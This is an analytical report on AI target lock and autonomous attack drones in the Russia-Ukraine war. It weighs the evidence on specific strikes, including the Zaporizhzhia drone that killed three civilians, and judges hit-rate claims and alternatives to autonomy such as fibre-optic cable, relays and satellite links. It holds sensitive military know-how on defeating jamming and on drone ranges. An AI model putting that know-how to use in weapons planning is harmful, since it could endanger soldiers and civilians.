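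Bombers stay parked for long periods, and planners can study an air base in satellite pictures. If they assigned each drone a specific parking place, the software only had to recognise the bomber there and steer to it. That would be close to marking one object, except that the planners marked it on a map or photograph before launch. If they told the drones to hit any bomber in a row, they chose the type of target and the area, and the software chose the aircraft.

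The difference may have mattered little to anyone but the planners for this target, because a drone that confused one bomber with another would still have hit a military aircraft at a military base. The same instruction would carry far more risk to civilians on a public road.

The raid certainly happened, but the account of AI's role in it rests on a statement by Ukraine, which had a reason to advertise its technology. The statement is moderate evidence that some drones finished their attacks without an operator link, and weak evidence that software chose among aircraft. Even after the raid, the Institute for the Study of War assessed that neither army was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider.

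### What the Hornet can do and what its crews allow

The Hornet is a winged attack drone with a range of more than 100 km, which Ukrainian units use against trucks and fuel tankers far behind the front. The American company Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supplies it to Ukraine. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a republished France 24 report, quotes George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, who said the Hornet's software can choose a target by itself after the drone loses contact with its pilot, but that the precise role of AI in the drone remained unclear. The manufacturer declined to comment on how the drone is piloted, and the Ukrainian army did not answer questions.

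In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer responsible for drones in the First Corps Azov of Ukraine's National Guard described how these attacks work. Commanders divide the supply roads among units. Intelligence staff tell each unit which vehicles and cargoes matter most, and the unit then sends out drones in what the officer called "hunting mode". By launch, people have chosen the type of target and the area, but not a specific vehicle.

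According to the officer, either the software or the operator can make that last choice. The Hornet can recognise a type of target and attack it without the operator's involvement, which lets a crew launch several drones at once. "Technically men can be out of this loop", the officer told TWZ, but Azov's policy is that only the operator decides to strike.

Barros was describing what the drone can do and the officer was describing what one corps permits, so both could be right. But the officer was not entirely consistent. He said at one point that a person "usually" takes the final decision, and at another that the decision belongs "exclusively" to the operator. "Usually" allows for exceptions, and even rare ones would add up in a campaign of daily attacks.

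Software may also propose the target and leave the operator only to approve it. If a Hornet finds a truck and draws a red square around it, and the operator checks the picture and agrees, a person has made the final decision. But the operator may not have seen the other vehicles on the road, and may have only seconds to look at this one. Whether the operator selected the target or only consented to the software's selection depends on how much of a chance they had to refuse.

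The policy also depends on the operator link. Azov has fitted some of its drones with Starlink terminals and other communication systems so that an operator can still see the road from far away. The interview doesn't cover what a Hornet does if that link fails before the operator has approved a target. The policy holds under jamming if the drone flies on without attacking, but if it keeps hunting, it could attack without approval.

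Videos of the strikes can't establish whether the Hornet chooses its own targets. They show a red square around a truck and then a dive, but the square, like the boxes in Russia's Lancet videos, may only be highlighting the vehicle for the person steering. TWZ also shows Russian trucks that crews had painted with white stripes and swirls, apparently to confuse the drones' software. The paint suggests that Russian drivers believe the Hornet recognises vehicles, but it would make just as much sense if the software only pointed out trucks to a human operator.

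Other Ukrainian units may have different policies. In March 2026, soldiers of the Khartiia brigade told 24 Канал that AI helped their Bumblebee drones, also from Schmidt's company, pick a target from a database, lock on to it and hit it. They said the drone could work with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

An officer who uses the Hornet and an outside analyst agree that it can select targets, which is fairly good evidence. The evidence that operators authorise each strike is weaker, because it comes from one anonymous officer speaking for his own corps, which has an interest in appearing to control its weapons. There is no public information on how often the software has chosen the target.

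### The strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026

The Molniya is a cheap, fixed-wing Russian attack drone made of plywood, with a range of up to 40 km. Ordinary versions need a pilot and a radio link. Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, found from intercepted video that some later versions can lock on to a target automatically. The interception shows that those drones were still transmitting video.

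At the start of July 2026, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya with no control antenna, carrying only a camera and a computer, had attacked a Ukrainian facility. He first said such drones might soon become fully autonomous. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reports that by 3 July he was calling the drone "the AI-enabled autonomous version" and warning that Russia had begun using it in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia.

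Three days later, one of a group of about six drones exploded near a petrol station in the city. It killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. RBC-Ukraine, a news agency, reported that day that two people had died and nine were wounded.

Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators concluded that software had chosen the drone's final target. Their reasons, as reported by Meduza, included that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers often used in robots, in the wreckage. The data were unencrypted and included pictures of the terrain and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of object the system could recognise and attack.

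The missing antenna and the radio silence are strong evidence that no one could steer the drones or call them off after launch. An operator could steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable without an antenna, and Beskrestnov said that Russia was testing a Molniya with such a cable, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). But investigators would expect to find the cable or its spool in the wreckage, and the accounts of this attack mention neither.

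A long-range drone can fly to a fixed point without an operator link, so the lack of a link doesn't show that software selected a target. The terrain pictures could have been used just to guide the drone to such a point. The onboard computer was able to run recognition software, but that doesn't prove it did. Only the code would be direct evidence of whether software selected a target, and the public has to rely on Ukrainian experts' description of it.

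Nvidia gave some independent support by confirming from photographs that the recovered hardware was a Jetson Orin. However, the wreckage that officials showed The New York Times came from two other drones that had failed to explode, and the newspaper's article did not show the remains of the one that killed the three civilians. Investigators therefore seem to have reconstructed that drone's behaviour partly from others of the same type. Usable wreckage may be scarce, since Beskrestnov found that one intercepted Molniya carried a separate circuit meant to destroy it when somebody opened the cover.

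CSIS applied similar reasoning to an earlier Russian drone, the V2U. Its *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* notes that captured examples had no parts for communicating with an operator but had enough computing power for AI software. Observers had also seen the drones act in ways that suggested they were choosing targets independently. Because the two designs share this unusual combination of parts, the conclusion about the Molniya is more believable.

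The investigators think that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that the software then looked for propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. If so, people chose a petrol station in a city as the place to attack and propane tanks as the type of target, and the software had to find and select a particular tank there.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before reaching the tanks, its target. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says it crashed into a wall.

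The deaths therefore don't by themselves show whether the software recognized its target correctly. It may have identified the tanks correctly and then flown badly, as a drone with an ordinary target lock or a poor pilot might have done. A pilot with a clear picture might have seen the wall in time, but after avoiding it would have gone on to hit propane tanks at a petrol station, which could have killed more people.

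Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system killed civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) is more cautious, reporting that experts "believe" these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The caution is reasonable because a drone that explodes as intended destroys much of the evidence, so earlier cases could have gone unnoticed. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

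It is well established that the drone killed three people, and there is strong evidence that nobody could control it in flight. There is good evidence that this type of Molniya can select targets, although nearly all of it comes from one side in the war. There is only moderate evidence that the software had selected a particular tank before this drone hit the wall.

### The claimed test near Chasiv Yar

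If a Ukrainian drone developer's account is true, software was selecting human targets two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. New Scientist published the claim on 10 June in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, said that Ukrainian forces had tested ten of the company's drones near the eastern towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024.

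The drones had four propellers and flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before switching to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site. The software then searched for targets by itself. He said the drones killed several Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck.

No one could watch the drones or intervene. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all". He also said that everything the drones found in the area would be dead.

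By this account, people chose the area and time, and the software selected the targets within it. The test was closer to an open search than the petrol station attack was, because "everything" is hardly a class of target. The software must still have had some way to distinguish targets from other objects, such as trees. But Bondar's warning that software can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians applies fully here. The only protection for anyone other than Russian troops was the planners' belief that no one else would be there, and someone could have arrived during the drones' ten-minute flight.

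The evidence is weak. The claim comes from one named man whose company makes drones, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Without video from the drones, anyone counting the dead would have needed another source, such as a later flight by a piloted drone. That flight could find bodies and a burnt-out truck, but in a heavily contested area it would be hard to tell which weapon had caused the damage.

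Kokhanovskyy's account is also more credible because he gave his name, the approximate place and the number of drones, and because he was describing something that Ukraine officially forbids. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack, which, taken literally, would outlaw every target lock in the Ukrainian army. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, which fits Ukrainian practice much better. It also reports that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules.

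Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took the episode as a sign that keeping people involved works better militarily. That may be right, but the ban could also explain why the company didn't run a second test.

### The tests in Crimea

In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Earlier, as minister for digital transformation, he had acknowledged that fully autonomous drones might be years away, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. The two statements are compatible, since a drone can pick its own target and still need people to launch it, plan its route and decide where it may search for targets.

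Fedorov's statement is good evidence that the tests are taking place, because he had recently been responsible for Ukraine's armed forces and the statement fits poorly with the official position that a human must make every decision to strike. It is much weaker evidence of what the tests involve. Meduza and Gizmodo both relay the statement, but neither names a type of drone or class of target, or describes whether an operator could cancel an attack.

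Meduza reports no known deaths from the Crimean attacks, whereas Gizmodo says only that there were no civilian casualties, which leaves open whether soldiers were killed. Hitting an empty, parked vehicle would be a much easier test than hitting a truck with a driver, and the public accounts don't establish which kind of test Ukraine has been running.

### Where the makers of target lock are heading

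Companies that sell target lock today are working towards giving the drone more of the choice of target. In October 2026, Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, told the Ukrainian news site LB.ua that it was already impossible to stop the technology's development. His company hopes pilots will eventually mark a point on a map instead of an object in the video.

Marking a truck on live video selects a target, while marking a point on a map selects only a place, although the two marks look alike to the person making them. When a drone sent to a map point arrives, either a pilot has to mark a truck through its camera, which needs a working link, or the software has to choose one.

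## How widely target lock is used and how well it works

Between early 2024 and late 2026, target lock went from a feature of a few experimental drones to one that Ukraine's armed forces buy routinely. There are few reliable figures on how many drones have it or how often they hit. The most quoted claim, which comes from interviews, is that it raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. There seem to be no public figures on how often a locked drone hits the wrong object.

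### Adoption since 2024

Russia probably fielded target lock first. Its forces began using machine vision on Lancet attack drones in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. On 6 January 2024, electronic warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported intercepting video from a Russian FPV drone that could acquire targets automatically, according to the Euromaidan Press article *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing*.

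Public footage of Ukrainian use followed in March, when Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones, shared a video from two mechanised brigades in which a drone locked on to a target and hit it after Russian jamming cut the operator link. He then set out to raise 50 million hryvnias ($1.2 million) for more than 1,300 such drones, or about $900 each. That is twice what Vyriy now charges for a drone with the TFL-1 module, although Sternenko's order included winged drones and drones for night use. By September 2025, Vyriy was fitting the module as standard to the Vyriy-10, one of the most widely used drones at the front, according to UNITED24 Media.

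In 2024 the Ukrainian state began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, CSIS found, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, cautioned that the real total might be much higher, according to Breaking Defense (2025). She also estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, which would have meant about a million drones.

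Ukraine almost certainly fitted guidance modules to well under half of its FPV drones in 2025. In November, officials described dozens of types of module in circulation, some fitted to thousands of drones, The Gaze reported. NORDA's deliveries of more than 50,000 modules by the end of the year suggest a larger total. But the state procurement agency alone delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. If all of NORDA's modules had gone onto those drones, they would have equipped about 2 percent of them. Reaching half would have taken more than 1.1 million modules from other suppliers.

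The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still "far more abundant" and caused most battlefield wounds, while the Kyiv Independent calls last-mile targeting "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. Both can be right if most units could get drones with last-mile targeting but flew them on a minority of missions.

There are even fewer figures for Russia. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day of a different drone that month, which is said to pick its own targets. That would be at most 1,500 a month, less than 1 percent of Ukraine's monthly drone use.

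*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of target lock on FPV drones to 2025 and its spread to longer-range, fixed-wing "middle strike" drones, such as the Hornet, to 2026. From that spring, the middle strike drones attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 km) behind the front. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of them a year, compared with millions of FPV drones, so they add little to the overall share of drones with target lock. They may still have a disproportionate effect, because they can reach roads that FPV drones cannot.

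### The share of drones equipped today

In the latest official figures, from August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in combat use and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones (*Smart weapons*). The ministry wants 100 percent of front-line drones to have this technology but did not publish the current percentage. The most recent public percentage appears to be Bondar's 0.5 percent for 2024, which is surely far too low by now.

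Even if the ministry reached its goal, some drones might still lack target lock. The ministry's definition of AI covers landmark navigation and target recognition as well as terminal guidance, and a drone could have one without the others.

Vivdych reports that 70 percent of the National Guard's drones are fibre-optic. These drones can have target lock too, but their crews don't need it to counter jamming because the control signal travels through the cable. If few of them have it, the share of all Guard drones with target lock can't be much more than 30 percent. The proportion of fibre-optic drones may be different in the army's brigades.

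In September 2026 the ministry reported that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave neither the starting number nor the number of attempts, so the increase could come entirely from using more drones, with no change in accuracy.

### Where the hit rates come from

Nearly all published figures on drones with target lock come from people who make or sell the drones, or who had already decided to use them.

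| Claim | Origin |
|---|---|
| Success rises from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent | Interviews by CSIS with Ukrainian military organisations and companies |
| Hits rise from 20 percent to 80 percent | The Fourth Law's founder, on preliminary results from one brigade, in The Kyiv Independent |
| Strikes become two to four times as effective | The same founder, in UNITED24 Media |
| Bumblebee drones score direct hits more than 70 percent of the time | A sales pamphlet, quoted by DroneXL (2026) |
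| Hornet drones succeed more than 80 percent of the time | A Russian Telegram channel, quoted by Modern Ghana |

CSIS notes that several interviewees from different organisations agreed on its figures. Their agreement makes an error by one person unlikely, but people in a small industry also repeat each other's numbers. CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This adds no evidence because it restates the same claim. A drone that hits 12 percent of the time needs about eight tries on average.

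The CSIS report's summary figure, "three to four times more likely to succeed", is at the low end of what its own ranges allow. A rise from 20 to 70 percent is 3.5-fold, and one from 10 to 80 percent is eightfold. Breaking Defense predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" if Ukraine gave half its drones AI guidance. But if half of a fixed number of drones became three to four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise only to 2 to 2.5 times the old level.

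The Fourth Law's claimed rise from 20 to 80 percent is fourfold, the top of the two- to fourfold range the company gives elsewhere. The brigade behind that claim may have had the best results of any customer. The Bumblebee's 70 percent figure could rest on a decent sample, because the drone had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, according to a manufacturer's pamphlet cited by The New York Times. It isn't clear whether the figure comes from those flights.

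The Russian channel has no obvious wish to flatter a Ukrainian weapon, but its estimate for the Hornet may still be too high. Russians under attack mainly learn about the drones that arrive and can't easily count those that crash on the way. A channel that wants better defences also has a reason to present the threat as serious.

### How good are pilots without it?

How much target lock improves results depends at least as much on the success rate without it, and sources disagree about that rate by a factor of three. Front-line operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time and that highly skilled operators typically manage 30 to 50 percent. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed Ukrainian official gave 30 to 50 percent as the general hit rate for hand-flown drones in summer 2024 and described it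 as a decline. The National Guard instructor quoted earlier put the best pilots at 70 to 80 percent, the same rate claimed for target lock.

A target lock that hits 70 to 80 percent of the time hits about five to eight times as often as a typical pilot, whose hit rate is 10 to 15 percent. It hits between 1.4 and 2.7 times as often as a skilled pilot, whose rate is 30 to 50 percent, and is no improvement over the instructor's best pilots.

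Soldiers who use both kinds of drone tend to support the lower estimates. A captain in the Khartiia brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons were often brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The commander who spoke to Watling likewise said his pilots avoided target lock while they had video. Target lock may help average pilots under jamming much more than good pilots on a clear link. That would still be a large military gain, since an army in a long war has many more average pilots than good ones.

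### Why the comparison may mislead

None of these figures comes from a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software, so several other differences between missions could be mistaken for an effect of target lock.

The choice of targets could explain much of the difference in hit rates. A hypothetical unit might hit 60 percent of parked vehicles and 10 percent of dugout entrances with either type of drone. If it sent four out of five hand-flown drones at dugouts and the rest at parked vehicles, it would hit 20 percent of its targets with them. If it used target-lock drones only against parked vehicles, it would hit 60 percent. The software would appear to have tripled the hit rate even though it had not helped. Units do have a reason to divide targets this way, since systems such as VGI-9 work best against large targets.

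Crews with a few special drones and plenty of ordinary ones may also save the special ones for clear days. The units that receive new equipment first are often already well organised. The New York Times describes Khartiia, which flies the Bumblebee, as one of Ukraine's most sophisticated units.

The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose 100 drones take off and 40 crash or lose their link before the pilot can mark a target. If 45 of the other 60 hit, the success rate is 75 percent for the lock and 45 percent for all flights. CSIS's low figures are for whole missions, but its high figures are for "target engagement", which could mean either rate.

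People also count different results as a "hit". According to CSIS, users of current systems expect only a strike within a "reasonable radius". A pilot attacking manually may call the same strike a failure if the target drives away. The Bumblebee that hit the warehouse wall would count as a direct hit even if the building was empty.

Pilots who prefer to fly by hand switch to target lock when jamming is bad, so it gets the harder missions, as it did at the warehouse. A comparison that accounted for this might favour the software more than these objections suggest. The available evidence makes it reasonable to believe that target lock substantially raises the hit rate under jamming near the target, but the fourfold figure is better treated as its sellers' hope.

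### What has changed since June 2025

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale, and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. Testimony from manufacturers supported this. The head of one firm had complained in summer 2024 of weak guidance algorithms. The manufacturer who called the technology "raw" said it worked normally on fixed-wing drones but only "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front, which had trouble following moving targets. Crews also struggled to get a quadcopter close enough to a target to use the technology. A Ukrainian company commander said the army was focused on fibre-optic drones at the time.

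The judgement about scale is now out of date. Vyriy began mass production with TFL-1 three months later, NORDA's deliveries had passed 50,000 by the end of the year, and the Hornet campaign began the following spring. Axe's claim that terminal guidance has "largely solved" the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay in early 2025 goes too far for FPV drones. If it were true, the National Guard would probably not have moved most of its flying to cable-controlled drones.

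Doubts about moving targets have also weakened. Euromaidan Press reported in 2025 that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit them. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, tested drones from seven companies. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in up to three attempts.

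This was the first large test of the technology under a single scenario with clear criteria, and it is better evidence than anything in the table above. Modules that hit 75 percent of the time would be expected to pass about six times out of seven, so the result fits the optimistic claims. The result also fits somewhat lower rates, because there were at most 21 flights and a module that hit only half the time would have an even chance of passing.

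Buyers can use the test to see which modules work, but not how much the software adds, because the ministry reports no attempts by pilots flying the same course by hand. A skilled pilot with clear video might have done just as well. The ministry also didn't publish each company's score or the vehicle's speed, and a car at walking pace is a much easier target than a truck on a main road.

### Jamming, bad weather and decoys

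The pilots in the September test took their hands off the controls, which imitates losing the link after the drone has locked onto its target. Jamming can also stop an attack much earlier. The company head who complained about algorithms in 2024 said Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard for pilots to keep a connection from launch. The ministry's account of the test doesn't mention jamming.

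In other Brave1 trials, eight manufacturers flew a new generation of FPV drones up to 25 km against targets while various electronic warfare systems were running, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Sternenko, by then an adviser to the defence minister, was promoting the project. Some of the drones completed all the tests, but the ministry's announcement gives no hit rates. It also doesn't specify whether the drones overcame the jamming with target lock or with better radios, so it doesn't show how well target lock works under jamming.

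CSIS describes a test in which a V-BAT, an American reconnaissance aircraft, flew with seven powerful jammers running at once. The aircraft passed, which showed that it could keep flying and navigating, but the test did not require it to hit anything.

Evidence on bad weather is mostly anecdotal. The Kyiv Independent watched a cheap attack drone called the D4 search for a civilian car in western Ukraine, using pictures a V-BAT had taken beforehand. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found the car. An FPV drone on its final approach has much less time to recover. At 100 km/h it covers 500 m in 18 seconds, so a wet lens at the wrong moment could make it miss. Developers told The Gaze that their software's behaviour varied with weather and visibility, but gave no figures.

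The CSIS report contradicts itself on decoys. Its summary credits AI software with countering decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye. The report later lists inflatable tanks and false artillery positions among the main problems for target recognition, and finds that they confuse both algorithms and people. It gives no test results for either claim. A simple target lock would not help, because it follows whatever the pilot marks. If the pilot marks an inflatable tank, the drone will hit it and the unit may record a success.

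### Strikes on the wrong object

A hit rate counts all misses the same, whatever the drone strikes instead. In the January 2024 footage discussed earlier, a Lancet turned away from an armoured vehicle at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. That would count as one miss, as would a crash in an empty field or a strike on a bus.

The most serious gap in the evidence is what happens when an attack fails, as 25 percent would if target lock hits 75 percent of the time. Some drones presumably fall short, fail to explode or strike the ground beside a truck that has turned. Others may follow the wrong vehicle until they hit it. An army that wants to save drones can treat these results alike, but a commander choosing whether to use the weapon near a village can't, because two systems with the same hit rate could pose very different risks to civilians.

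Official statistics don't separate how widely target lock is used from how well it works. For example, the ministry's monthly figures come from єБали, a programme that rewards units for confirmed hits. The August 2026 total includes more than 60,000 Russian drones, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Більше 60 тис. ворожих безпілотників уразили у серпні Сили оборони* (2026). Such totals leave out failed attempts, and a unit has little to gain by submitting a video of its drone hitting the wrong target.

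Published figures for the software have the same bias. The ministry's *Smart weapons* article states that Avengers, a system for analysing battlefield video, detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment in it. That figure shows how much equipment the system misses, but not how often it marks a tractor as a tank, which is the error that could endanger someone. CSIS describes a Ukrainian targeting kit, ZIR, that can tell civilian cars and minivans from military vehicles. It gives the kit's precision as roughly 90 cm, which measures how close a drone lands to its chosen target, but gives no rate for confusing one class of vehicle with another.

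Public databases of AI failures don't fill the gap either. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-run archive, holds a copy of the New York Times article on target lock, but the article is reporting, not a record of strikes. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has an entry for the September test, *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), with an AI-generated summary that repeats the number of companies that passed. Both depend on what journalists or governments publish, so they won't include strikes on the wrong object that nobody reports.

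Detecting a rare error would take many more test flights. If one locked drone in 50 went to the wrong object, a test of 21 flights would more likely than not include no such case. At that rate, 50,000 drones would make 1,000 strikes on the wrong object. Nobody outside the armed forces can say whether the true rate is higher or a hundred times lower.

Ukraine's armed forces could probably check, for at least some attacks, whether the drone hit the object the pilot marked. A second drone often films the strike, and Ukraine already has a collection of 5 million labelled battlefield images for training its software. The comparison would need no new technology. But where no second drone was filming, the record may end when the link is lost, and the wreckage usually lies on Russian-held ground, where Russian soldiers are best placed to examine it. Investigators could reconstruct the Zaporizhzhia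 strike largely because the Russian drones came down in a city that Ukraine controls.

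## Keeping the operator connected by cable, relay or satellite

Terminal autonomy is one of several ways to deal with jamming, though manufacturers present it as the answer. An army can also run a cable to the drone, relay the radio signal through another aircraft, or connect by satellite. How well these substitute for autonomy depends mostly on how far away the target is.

### Flying on a cable

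A fibre-optic drone carries a reel of thin glass fibre and unwinds it in flight. Pulses of light in the fibre carry video to the pilot and commands to the drone. A jammer floods an antenna with radio noise, but this link has no antenna, so the noise can't get in.

The cable also gives the pilot a clear picture when the drone is behind a ridge, below the treetops or inside a building, where a radio link may fail even with no jammer nearby. In November 2026, Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's television channel, reported that a Russian pilot with the call sign Boychik said cable control let crews steer drones directly into fortified positions and dugouts.

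A fibre-optic link works at ground level, so the drone can also land beside a road and wait with its camera running until a vehicle arrives. 24 Канал reported in September 2026 that Ukrainian units were using fibre-optic drones for ambushes. Target lock is a poor substitute for the cable in an ambush, because there is no target to lock on to when the drone lands.

Fibre-optic cable has been an alternative to machine vision from the start. Russia began using fibre-optic drones effectively in mid-2024, and the Institute for the Study of War thought its developers had probably pursued them to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. Ukraine also turned to cable after struggling with its own software, and in June 2025 it was still trying to catch up with Russian production. By September 2026, 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard were fibre-optic, up from about a fifth,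 according to Vivdych.

The Guard put most of its drones on cables, although it could have bought target-lock modules for $50 to $100 each. This shift is the best evidence against the claim that jamming makes terminal autonomy unavoidable. The figure counts drones, not hits, so it can't show which design works better. Other parts of the armed forces may also have chosen differently.

A Russian air-defence platoon commander, quoted in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ* (2026), put the chance of jamming Ukraine's heavy fibre-optic drones at 50-50. Jamming cannot enter the fibre, so if he is right, it must affect something else on board, such as a satellite navigation receiver or a backup radio. His claim that anti-aircraft guns, machine guns and FPV drones bring these drones down is more plausible.

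### What the cable costs

Ordinary coated fibre weighs roughly 70 g per kilometre, so 10 km weighs about 0.7 kg and 50 km about 3.5 kg, not counting the reel. This weight leaves a small drone with less capacity for explosive or battery. The Ukrainian company F-Drones advertises a compact model that carries 1 kg and flies 6 km on fibre (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*). At 70 g per kilometre, its fibre would weigh about 0.4 kg.

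Fibre-optic reels have grown much longer. A Russian soldier who winds them said that 10 km was a serious achievement when he started and that crews now talk of 50 km, according to Zvezda's *Дроновод сообщил об увеличении дальности оптоволоконных БПЛА в пять раз* (2026). Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reports that a Chinese company sells reels of up to 100 km in Russia. But a small drone may not be able to use a reel that long. By one estimate, 100 km of fibre weighs 7 kg, and even a 50 km flight would take 50 minutes at 60 km/h, longer than the battery of a typical FPV drone lasts. Very long cables need bigger drones, which cost more and are easier to see.

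The drone lays the fibre behind it instead of dragging it, so steady flight puts little strain on the cable. But a sudden turn or burst of speed can snap it, as can a branch, a power line or a passing truck. Pilots therefore have to fly more gently and avoid doubling back over the cable, which gives gunners more time to shoot at the drone.

When the fibre breaks, the pilot loses both the video and control of the drone. Unless the drone also has target lock, the effect is the same as jamming. The pilot can therefore take over until impact only on flights where the cable stays intact. There seem to be no public figures on how often it breaks.

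Supply could limit the use of cable more than any of this. Each flight uses up its fibre, and Ukraine was flying more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. If each had trailed 10 km of fibre, they would have used 2 million km a month. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and 3DTech, a Ukrainian maker of fibre-optic drones, told RBC-Ukraine that imported components were among the industry's difficulties.

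### Relaying the radio signal

A relay is a second aircraft, or sometimes a mast, that receives the radio signal and passes it on. Its height can give it a line of sight to both the pilot and a drone that has dropped behind a hill, so it works well over hilly terrain and long distances.

A relay helps much less against a jammer beside the target. In the earlier example, with equally powerful transmitters, noise from a jammer 200 m away reached the drone 2,500 times stronger than commands from a pilot 10 km away. If a relay with the same power flew 2 km from the drone, the commands would arrive 25 times stronger than before, but the noise would still be 100 times stronger than the commands. For its commands to match the noise, the relay would have to fly within 200 m of the drone, where the defenders could shoot it down.

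The relay also needs its own crew, battery and frequencies, and frequencies are already scarce at the front. If the relay fails, every drone that depends on it loses its link.

For long-range strikes, some developers have turned to autonomy instead of trying to keep the operator connected. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Ukrainian "mother drone" that first flew in combat trials in May 2025 and carries two FPV drones up to 300 km. It could in principle stay overhead and relay their video to a pilot. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, instead advertised its ability to find and strike targets by itself. The institute considered its effectiveness and actual degree of autonomy unclear.

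### Satellite links and the dive

A satellite terminal on the drone sends video to the operator through a satellite. Hills between the drone and the operator don't block the signal, and the operator can be hundreds of kilometres away. Many of Ukraine's middle strike drones use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The largest include the FP-2, which has a range of up to 700 km and can carry up to 200 kg, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

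The connection is least dependable at the end of the attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, explained in August 2026 that the Hornet's Starlink signal can disappear during sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive, 24 Канал reported. This is probably because the antenna needs a view of the sky and turns away from it when the drone banks hard or dives. Target lock then finishes the attack. Zhluktenko gave no figure for how often the signal drops, but by his account a Hornet operator can lose the chance to intervene even without jamming.

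### When the provider limits the link

On 14 October 2026, terminals using Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, stopped working on Ukrainian drones that flew faster than 100 mph (161 km/h). Ukraine's forces had no warning, according to electronic warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

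Pilots also reported losing the connection for 10 to 20 seconds at lower speeds of 110 to 120 km/h, according to NV's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (2026). A drone travels roughly 300 to 670 m in that time, about the distance over which makers of target lock say their software can take control. Flying slower keeps the link but makes the drone easier to shoot down. A drone that cruises below the speed limit might also lose the link by exceeding the limit in a dive.

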